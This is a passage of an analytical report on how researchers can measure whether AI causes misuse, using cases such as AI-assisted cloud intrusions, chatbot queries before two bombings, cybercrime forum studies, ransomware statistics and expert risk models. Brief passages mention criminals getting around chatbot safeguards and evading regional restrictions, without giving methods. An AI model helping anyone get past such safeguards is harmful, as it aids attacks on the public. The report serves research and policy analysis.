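To measure how AI changed an operation, investigators need to know what the operation would have looked like without it. Anthropic's written case studies give figures for AI-assisted operations, such as the roughly three hours it took to get from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems. They don't give figures for the same attackers before they adopted AI, or for similar attackers who never did. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier, but this is an informed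 judgement by professional investigators, not an observed baseline.

Suppose a criminal group's records from two similar months look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked | 10 | 50 |
| Companies breached | 2 | 5 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 20% | 10% |

Attacks rise fivefold but breaches only 2.5-fold, so the success rate halves. An investigator who saw only the right-hand column could describe a fast and very large operation but could not calculate any of these changes. If the group had already been breaching five companies a month, the same column would fit with no extra breaches.

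Depth is the hardest of the three to define. It might mean how far attackers get inside a network, how sensitive the stolen data is, or how much technical knowledge the attackers can draw on. Investigators who haven't agreed on a definition could score the same intrusion differently. A large gain in depth, or in either of the other two, may also add little harm. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, and says that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

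Better baselines are possible. Police who seize an attacker's computers could compare his operations from before and after he started using AI, if his targets and skills hadn't changed much. Security companies could compare AI-assisted intrusions with unassisted ones against similar victims, though attackers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. Researchers could make the cleanest comparison by rebuilding a victim's network in a laboratory and randomly assigning professional testers to attack it with or without AI, but the testers might differ from the real attacker.

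### Two bombings and the chatbot queries

The public evidence about AI's role in violent attacks can be much thinner than the evidence about its role in computer intrusions. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police later announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

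Livelsberger's queries to ChatGPT are established, but it is an inference that the answers helped him. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The company has an interest in playing down its product's role, but its claim about public information bears on the fourth question, and outsiders could check it by comparing the answers with ordinary search results. Livelsberger's military career bears on the first question, since a special forces soldier may have known much of this already. Headlines about a bomber who had planned his attack with ChatGPT left readers to assume that its answers made a difference, which the police had not shown.

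The other attack came on 17 May 2025, when Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomb killed him and injured four other people. The following month, federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with material for explosives. According to their complaint, records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching explosives a few days before Park came to stay with him in late January.

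Bartkus made the queries months before the attack, so they at least pass the hoop test of coming first. But they don't show whether he followed the answers, or whether he had already learned the same things elsewhere. The complaint also describes an accomplice, Park, who allegedly sent him materials and spent about two weeks at his home. Without the chatbot, Bartkus would still have had the internet and the help of Park, without whom he might not have obtained the materials. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the prosecutors' account of his contribution was never tested at trial.

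To go further in either case, investigators would need to compare the chatbot's answers with the device and look for a distinctive choice or mistake that appeared in both. They would also need the attackers' other searches, books and messages from the same weeks. If a report mentions only the chatbot queries, readers cannot tell whether the chatbot was the attacker's main source or whether those queries were a few among hundreds of searches.

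## Studies of online communities, crime statistics and natural experiments

Researchers can learn little about how other attackers use AI from two bombers' chatbot queries. For broader evidence, they can read the forums where criminals talk to each other, or look for changes in crime figures after AI tools became available. These sources cover thousands or even millions of events, but most record both AI use and harm without showing whether one led to the other.

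### What people write on cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and were started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two coders then read 3,203 of these threads, sorting what they found into themes as they went.

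The way Hughes and colleagues chose forum threads affected what they saw. They drew some at random and some from computer-generated topics, and used a language model to select others that seemed relevant to AI-assisted programming. The threads selected by the model were longer and more detailed, but the researchers warn that these alone would have been wholly misleading, because most forum members were using AI for other things, some of which never appeared in the model's selection.

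Interest in AI was much more common than evidence that it helped. In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described a useful result. People who claimed to have developed one much-publicised product eventually wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT.

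Forum members did use ordinary chatbots, mostly for generic programming and often for day jobs or hobby projects. Experienced programmers reported saving time. Beginners couldn't spot the chatbots' mistakes, and ready-made attack scripts worked better for them. From January 2026, AI-assisted programming became routine on the forums. In a later sample, running to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found many complaints from newcomers who couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and from people who had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

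AI made the most difference in businesses that were already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, but using it didn't necessarily make people richer. Owners of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and responded by using AI to produce more pages. A researcher who compared earnings with AI use might conclude that using AI had made them poorer, when in fact falling income had led them to adopt it.

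The number of threads about a use of AI is also a poor measure of how many people have adopted it. Discussion of automated article-writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it declined because the methods had started to work, so people had less need to discuss them.

They conclude that up to mid-2026 there was no evidence of AI causing major disruption to the "hacking" side of cybercrime. Part of their argument is that if AI had given beginners new abilities, they would have expected other members to start selling tools and guides based on it, and they didn't find this. That is a good argument about open forums, where sellers advertise, but a weaker one about skilled groups that work in private. The state-sponsored group that ran intrusions through Claude Code had no reason to post a tutorial, so its campaign is compatible with the forum findings.

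In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied 163 threads from 21 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They selected these from 12,707 threads that their search returned for the first seven months of 2025. They rated 40% of the conversations as technically basic and 32% as advanced, though a single thread could include both experts and beginners. Members named 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice, and experienced criminals often doubted the sellers' claims.

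Dupont and colleagues point out two problems with all research of this kind. Some of the apparent criminals are undercover security analysts who have to post regularly to stay credible, so real criminals may be less interested in AI than they seem. Real criminals may also keep their best methods to themselves, which would hide the successes researchers are looking for.

Dupont and colleagues based much of their coding on a standard account of how innovations spread, in which people hear about a new tool, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, use it, and then check whether it met their expectations. Forum posts are good evidence about opinions, but to learn whether the tool met expectations, a researcher would need to see the work done with it, and preferably similar work done without AI.

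### Communities and individuals

Suppose two forums have 1,000 members each. On the first, 600 members use AI and 100 have broken into a company's network. On the second, 200 use AI and 20 have broken into a network. The first forum has three times as many AI users and five times as many intruders, so it is tempting to conclude that AI users are more likely to be intruders. But the totals for the first forum fit all of these possibilities:

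| Possibility | Intruders among 600 AI users | Intruders among 400 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI users are less likely to be intruders | 30 (5%) | 70 (17.5%) |
| No difference | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| AI users are more likely to be intruders | 90 (15%) | 10 (2.5%) |

Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups is called the ecological fallacy. The first forum may attract more experienced people, who break into more networks and are quicker to try new software. With only each forum's totals, a researcher can't compare specialists with specialists, as in the earlier example of 100,000 people. The same problem applies to a finding that countries with more AI use publish more dual-use virology.

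Individual records would show which row of the table is correct, though not whether AI had enabled anyone.

Gains for individual scammers also may not add up to a gain for scammers as a group. If AI lets one romance scammer contact twice as many people, some of his new victims may be people whom another scammer would have cheated. Forum members described a saturated market and a shrinking supply of victims. In such a market, every scammer who adopts AI could do better than those who don't, while the total amount stolen hardly changes.

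### Eighty per cent of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four listed authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

Siegel and colleagues had records of 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. They list eight such groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to Funksec with 74, and the eight totals add up to 2,272. So they counted every attack by a group with the AI label, whether or not the attack used AI. This is the ecological fallacy again, because they treated a description of the group as a fact about each of its attacks.

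If each of the eight groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, about 227 attacks, or 8% of the total, would have involved AI, but this way of counting would still give 80.83%. The figure also depends heavily on a few labels, and it falls to 52% without LockBit.

Even if attackers had used AI in all 2,272 attacks, it might not have caused them. A group that used a chatbot to polish a ransom note would have attacked anyway. Siegel and colleagues also described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both spread in 2017 by ordinary automation.

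Security researchers criticized the paper that autumn. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense. Techzine reports that MIT removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was in progress. The withdrawal leaves the share of ransomware attacks that involved AI unknown, and the share that depended on AI even less certain. It doesn't show that ransomware groups were managing without AI.

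### One and a half million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the US system through which technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows that reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people took the rise as a measure of how much abuse material AI was producing.

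Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) explained that it had been scanning data from the public web before using it to train AI models. The scans produced 1,098,047 reports of images and videos that seemed to match known abuse material. Amazon's staff later reviewed the reports, confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other 99.6% as false matches.

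Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons, such as finding an AI-made image or finding an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with the box ticked. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made material, but newspapers and senators cited the total as evidence of a flood of it. Amazon had given few details, and the public could not tell what the ticks meant until a Bloomberg investigation in January 2026.

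Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase. NCMEC's full-year figures, published two months later, make that less certain. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received about 330,000 in 2025, nearly five times the 2024 total. The increase outside Amazon could be even larger, because the 2024 total may include some or all of the roughly 31,000 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year.

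Of the remaining reports, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 7,000 about people making or possessing AI-generated abuse material, 30,000 about people trying to make it from an uploaded image and a text prompt, and 145,000 about people using AI tools to alter abuse files without a prompt. Another 133,000 didn't contain enough information to show what the AI had done. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children directly victimised by AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. The number of reports, however, depends partly on how many companies look for such material and how they fill in the form.

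Changes in the law can have the same effect. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to a law that widened companies' duty to report, and regards the new figure as closer to the truth. Because the rise coincided with the spread of AI, someone who didn't know about the law might have attributed it to AI.

### Before and after ChatGPT

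Researchers can look more carefully for an effect by checking whether a trend changed at a particular moment. An interrupted time series uses the trend before an event to predict what would have happened without it, then compares the prediction with what did happen. The usual model is

reports in a week = a + b × week + c × after + d × weeks since the event

The variable "after" is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the weekly trend before the event, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend.

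Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this model to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses, filed on the website AbuseIPDB between January 2022 and October 2023. They estimated a jump of 1.12 million reports a week, with a 95% interval from 625,000 to 1.61 million. This was an increase of roughly 24% over the 4.6 million or so reports that, by their model, would otherwise have been filed in the week of the release. They also found a jump of 722 reports a week on a second website, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

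For malicious addresses, the change in trend (d) was −16,670 a week, which Luu and Samuel call trivial next to the initial jump of 1.12 million. But after 47 weeks, near the end of their data, it would have shrunk the gap between the actual and predicted figures by about 780,000, or 70%. The estimate of d is uncertain and could be zero, so the data are compatible with both a lasting rise and one that had mostly gone within a year.

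A bigger problem is that other events around the time of ChatGPT's release could explain the rise in reports. FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in the same month, and its customers were obvious targets for scammers. Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin, but that doesn't capture all the effects of the collapse. Reports could also have risen because more companies had connected their security software to AbuseIPDB, which accepts automated reports.

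The 24% jump was also immediate, which is faster than one would expect if AI were the cause. Criminals would have needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do for them, and Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of getting around chatbots' safeguards picked up only after a few months. One could check this simply by rerunning the analysis with false release dates, such as 1 July 2022. If several of those dates also produced large jumps, the November jump would be weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

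Counting AI-written text wouldn't show whether AI enables misuse either. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that machine-generated text became more common in collections of real disinformation after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that propagandists adopted the technology, but AI text may have replaced human text. If criminals keep sending a million phishing emails a month while the share written by AI rises from 10% to 50%, the number of phishing emails hasn't grown. To find an effect on victims, researchers would also need to know how many emails were sent and how many people fell for them.

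### A propaganda site that adopted AI

A change inside one organisation is easier to study than a change across the whole internet. DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. It was filled with stories from elsewhere, which helped invented ones pass as real news, such as a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. They then started using AI to rewrite articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. It could date the change because one article from that day still contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

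After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that drop as the baseline. This was the cautious choice, because a comparison with the slow months would have shown a larger increase.

It still isn't obvious why AI writing would have raised output, because copying an article takes less work than rewriting one. Leaked fragments of the operators' instructions show that they were also using AI to score articles by importance, presumably to decide which ones to use. The operators may have automated the whole process at once, in which case a simple copying program might have produced much of the increase. They may also have hired people or received more money. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other internal changes.

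AI more clearly affected which sources the site could use. The operators began taking articles from Fox News and a range of Russian state media. They had the AI translate articles where necessary and rewrite them to be cynical about the US government and NATO, which a copying program couldn't have done.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a greater variety of topics. Their measure was entropy:

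H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0. One that is half about crime and half about Ukraine scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues call almost double, though it is an increase of 55%.

The higher average entropy is weak evidence of wider coverage, because entropy was calculated for each article and then averaged. A site with a thousand articles, each on a single different topic, would score 0. A higher average shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which could be a side effect of AI rewriting.

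Another analysis used a language model to score how strongly articles related to particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the site adopted AI, so the war could have produced more articles about violence. The increases remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The new sources could also explain the increases, since Fox News may cover more crime. But if AI allowed the operators to use Fox News, the change of sources is part of AI's effect, and adjusting for it would hide some of that effect.

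Finally, a survey experiment compared articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site no less credible. The earlier articles were a demanding baseline because other outlets had written them for real audiences. If the articles were as persuasive as before and there were 2.4 times as many, the operation had more persuasive material to spread. Whether it persuaded more people depends on how many read the extra articles.

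### Adding a comparison group

The studies of ChatGPT's release and of DC Weekly would both have been stronger with a comparison group. If DC Weekly's operators had also run a similar site without AI, and its output had grown 1.5-fold that autumn, something other than AI would probably explain part of DC Weekly's 2.4-fold increase. AI's share would be closer to 1.6-fold (2.4 ÷ 1.5).

This method is called difference-in-differences:

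effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose one country bans AI chatbots and its neighbour doesn't. Researchers count the phishing campaigns that criminals in each country launch in the month before the ban and the month after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 400 | 440 | +40 |
| Country without it | 300 | 390 | +90 |
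| Difference in differences | | | −50 |

Phishing in the first country increased by 40 campaigns, 50 fewer than expected from the change in its neighbour. Without that comparison, the increase could make the ban look like a failure. The two countries don't need to start at the same level because the method compares changes, so lasting differences between them, such as the size of their criminal populations, cancel out.

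The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both countries would have seen the same change without the ban. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether phishing changed by similar amounts in the two countries beforehand. Suppose that in the month before the ban, phishing had risen from 380 to 400 campaigns in the first country and from 230 to 300 in the second. The increase was already 50 campaigns smaller in the first country, so the ban may have had no effect.

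"The same change" can mean the same number of campaigns or the same percentage. Phishing rose by 90 campaigns in the second country, or 30%. Assuming the same 30% rise in the first country, phishing there would have gone from 400 to 520 campaigns without the ban, and the ban's estimated effect would be −80 instead of −50. Researchers have to decide which kind of trend is more plausible, preferably before they see the result.

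Where researchers measure the crime also matters. Phishing emails cross borders, so a ban in one country would do little to protect its residents from criminals abroad, and counting victims there could make an effective ban look useless. Counting malicious internet addresses in that country wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers often work through other people's computers in other countries.

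### Bans, outages and rare events

A ban or an outage can serve as a natural experiment when it changes AI access for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. In spring 2023, for example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after a dispute over data protection. The regulator wasn't responding to a crime wave, so if Italian cybercrime changed, it would be more likely that the ban caused the change than that the change caused the ban. A ban that a government imposes because attacks are rising would be harder to interpret.

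People can get around a ban, and Anthropic has described cases of researchers evading its regional restrictions. Comparing countries with and without a ban would therefore understate any help that AI gives. People can also switch to another company's model during an outage, so an outage at one company may show very little about what AI as a whole contributed.

Outages are useful to study because nobody can prepare for them, but most are short, so they suit research on computer intrusions better than research on slower kinds of misuse. An attacker whose AI agents do nearly all the work might have to stop within minutes. Investigators could compare attacks that seem to use the affected model with attacks that use conventional tools, before and during the outage. If only the attacks that seem to use the model slowed down, those attackers were relying on it at that moment, though they might still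 finish the attack the next day.

Tighter safeguards also change access. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse. The complaints show that safeguards got in people's way, but not how many crimes they prevented. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for services that make fake nude images, since a higher price could mean access has become harder. Higher demand would also raise the price, so researchers would need to know how many images the services sell as well.

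These designs are poorly suited to studying biological misuse because attacks are so rare. Suppose there is on average one serious attempt a year worldwide, and removing AI everywhere would halve that rate. The chance of seeing no attempt in a given month would be about 96% during a global ban and about 92% without one. A month with no attempts would therefore be almost no evidence that the ban had worked.

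A longer ban wouldn't help much. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the rate of attempts, researchers would need to see nearly 50 attempts in a period with AI and about half as many in an equally long period without it. At one attempt a year with AI, that would take almost a century, during which AI, biology and defences against disease would all change greatly. Attempts are also secret and can take years to prepare, so researchers might not know which period an attempt belonged to.

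Researchers could instead study more common events, such as suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, or measure how long laboratories take to complete dual-use projects. If an AI ban slowed these projects, that would be evidence that AI had been speeding them up. But nearly everyone affected would be a legitimate scientist, and their delays might be weak evidence of how much AI helps someone planning an attack.

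## Expert estimates, risk models and decisions

Biological attacks are so rare that counting them would take too long to show whether AI makes them more common. For outcomes this rare, analysts can divide the outcome into smaller events, ask experts how likely each one is, and combine the answers. Companies and governments have to decide what to allow while the causal question is still open.

### A risk model for computer attacks

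Researchers from SaferAI and other organisations tried this in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated the expected yearly loss:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small changes compound in a formula like this. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

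To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. They assumed an attacker has to succeed at every step. For their baseline, in which AI gives attackers negligible help, they used figures from law enforcement, security companies and the trade press.

The researchers had no data on how AI changes each factor, so they asked experts. Nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part. The experts looked at hacking exercises of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks and estimated what an attacker could do with an AI able to solve each one. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. A single kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight kinds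 of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine risk models, most of all for amateur phishing. This proportion doesn't apply to cybercrime in general, because the researchers deliberately left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. The phishing result is also weakly supported, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

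In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the loss. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for a ransom is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $27 million, with an average of $6 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges like this, so a risk model could show AI reducing harm when the experts had only expressed more certainty.

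The researchers compared estimates from human experts and experts simulated by language models for the small-company ransomware attack. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Even close agreement would not have shown that either group was right, since both may have drawn on the same reports about AI and crime.

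Combining expert estimates in a model does not turn them into causal evidence. If all nine experts had believed that AI was useless to criminals, the same formulas would have produced no uplift, even though real attacks would have been the same. Running the model thousands of times shows how the experts' uncertainty adds up, but it can't correct a mistake they share. The model also leaves out improvements in defences and assumes that attackers can get round an AI's safeguards, both of which push the estimates up.

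The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for showing where experts disagree. Two experts whose estimates of total risk differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about how many new attackers AI will attract, and they can then look for evidence about that.

### Seven steps to an attack

The result depends heavily on assumptions about the steps. Suppose an attack has seven steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

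If a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing it is about 0.8%. If AI makes one step certain, that chance doubles to 1.6%. If AI instead raises every step from 50% to 60%, the chance becomes 0.6⁷, or 2.8%, which is about 3.6 times the original. Small improvements at every step can therefore increase the chance of success more than making one step certain. They are also harder to detect. A trial of a single step would need nearly 400 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 50% to 60%.

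Retries change the picture. The second row of the table allows up to three independent tries at each step.

| | Without AI | One step certain | Every step at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Up to three tries per step | 39% | 45% | 63% |

With retries, raising every step's chance of success to 60% multiplies the overall chance by 1.6 instead of 3.6, but adds 24 percentage points instead of 2. Speed alone can also provide a large uplift. If AI made no step easier but saved enough time for three tries at each step instead of one, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 39% (first column).

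Real retries help less than this, because a failed intrusion may alert the victim, and someone who misunderstands a laboratory method will probably fail again for the same reason. Even with unlimited tries, only nine of the 153 novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed all three core tasks.

Steps may also depend on each other because the same people tend to succeed at all of them. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but 24% of attackers complete all seven, nearly all of them skilled. If AI raises the unskilled group's chance from 10% to 30% at every step, the average rises to 60%, as before. But overall success rises only from 23.91% to 23.93%, because an unskilled attacker's chance of completing all seven steps is still only about 0.02% (0.3⁷).

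The cyber researchers tried to deal with this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step, given success at the previous one. In this example, the right answers would be 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest. An expert who thought about each step separately and answered 50% every time would underestimate the attackers' overall chance of success by a factor of 30.

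Hong and colleagues' results show the same problem in real data. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts that 1.2% of the internet-only arm and 2.0% of the AI arm would complete all three, or two or three people across both arms. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The tasks were not independent, because virus production required some progress in cell culture and able people probably did well at several tasks. Multiplication also predicts that AI would raise the chance of finishing all three by more than half, but the actual rate was slightly lower with AI.

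### Forecasting the laboratory trial

That trial also provided a rare test of expert judgement. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each arm would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives median forecasts, with the difference between them in the last column.

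| | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The median forecast for the AI arm was five times too high. The virology experts, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, but the ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 of these experts.

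The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been less wrong about its relative effect. All three forecast differences in the table lie above the trial's 95% interval, which ended at a gain of 6.9 percentage points. The forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by between 1.3 and 2.3, which the trial was too small to rule out.

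Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a catastrophic disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined such an outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

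The forecasters also agreed more with each other the second time. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved their forecasts toward the group's.

Perhaps the most useful question was hypothetical. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only slightly more than double the estimated risk, presumably because the forecasters expected other obstacles to remain. Recording these answers in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

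The trial shows that a panel of specialists can be badly wrong about a clearly defined outcome only months away, whereas the nine cybersecurity experts were estimating quantities that may never be measured. But one trial can't show that experts generally exaggerate what AI does, and Parry and colleagues note that most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores would rise.

### Many small steps

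Experts who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether to restrict it, because they compare it with different baselines. Much of this dispute goes back to the marginal-risk framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024. The argument for comparing a new model with what is already available is that if a free model gives attackers the same help, withholding the new one inconveniences scientists without stopping any attackers.

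The main objection to comparing each model only with the previous one is the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed. Suppose each of 20 successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the model before it. No affordable trial could detect an increase that small. After 20 releases, the chance would be 2.7 times the original (1.05²⁰), yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added almost nothing.

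One reply is to fix the baseline. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling* recommends limiting absolute risk above a given baseline, such as a world without AI. If the limit in the example were twice the original risk, the 15th release would cross it. Stopping there would prevent that release's increment and the five that followed, provided that the limit applied to everyone. The developer could still correctly object that its release added no more than the first and that attackers would still have the 14th.

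A company can't make its competitors follow its own safety commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

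Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, addresses the accumulation problem by assessing two levels of risk. The first is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. The second is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, so a company can't use its rivals' carelessness as an excuse. Under Anthropic's policy, if industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company can still use the argument under these rules, but they expose it to criticism.

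The marginal argument is strongest when a rival's model has been shown to give equal help with weaker protections. Trials seldom show this, because most compare AI with the internet, not with another company's model. The argument is weaker for a government than for a company, because a government may be able to restrict the rival's model too.

### Acting on a probability

A decision-maker who can't settle whether AI causes harm can still compare the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. The basic rule is to act when probability times harm exceeds the cost of a restriction. Since a restriction rarely removes the whole risk, a more exact version is

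(chance of harm without the restriction − chance with it) × harm > cost of the restriction

Decisions about restricting AI still depend on causation, specifically on how much the AI changes the probability that an attack succeeds. If attackers would succeed just as often without the AI, restricting it would not lower that probability, so no restriction is justified.

Suppose a pandemic would do $20 trillion of damage and restricting AI answers about biology costs $1 billion a year in lost research. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than 0.005 percentage points. That change is too small to detect in a trial or in crime statistics, so anyone who insisted on statistically significant evidence would never act. But someone can always invent a small reduction in risk that would justify a ban, so the estimate needs reasons that other people can check.

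thezvi describes how Anthropic estimated one such probability in August 2026, for new biological weapons far worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Ten such actors would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range that thezvi reports.

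He thinks even the top of that range is too low. One of his objections is that the steps aren't independent, because a state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try. If so, AI that made success easier would raise the first number as well as the second.

The width of the range matters as much as its position. If a catastrophe would cause $20 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $40 billion a year at the top of the range and $100 million at the bottom. A restriction that prevented a tenth of the risk would be worth $4 billion a year at the top and $10 million at the bottom. If both estimates seemed equally likely, it would be worth about $2 billion a year, enough to justify the $1 billion cost. The high estimate accounts for almost all of that average, so wide uncertainty about a catastrophe can strengthen the case for precaution.

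Since October 2024, Anthropic's procedures have required it to show that a model is far from a danger threshold, so failing to rule out danger can be enough to trigger protections, as it was for Claude Opus 4. The METR essay on the laboratory trial argues for preparing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Safeguards take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce how many legitimate questions a model refuses.

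Waiting for evidence is safer when a company can reverse its decision. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, and METR's essay suggests that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### "Significantly help" or "functionally substitute"

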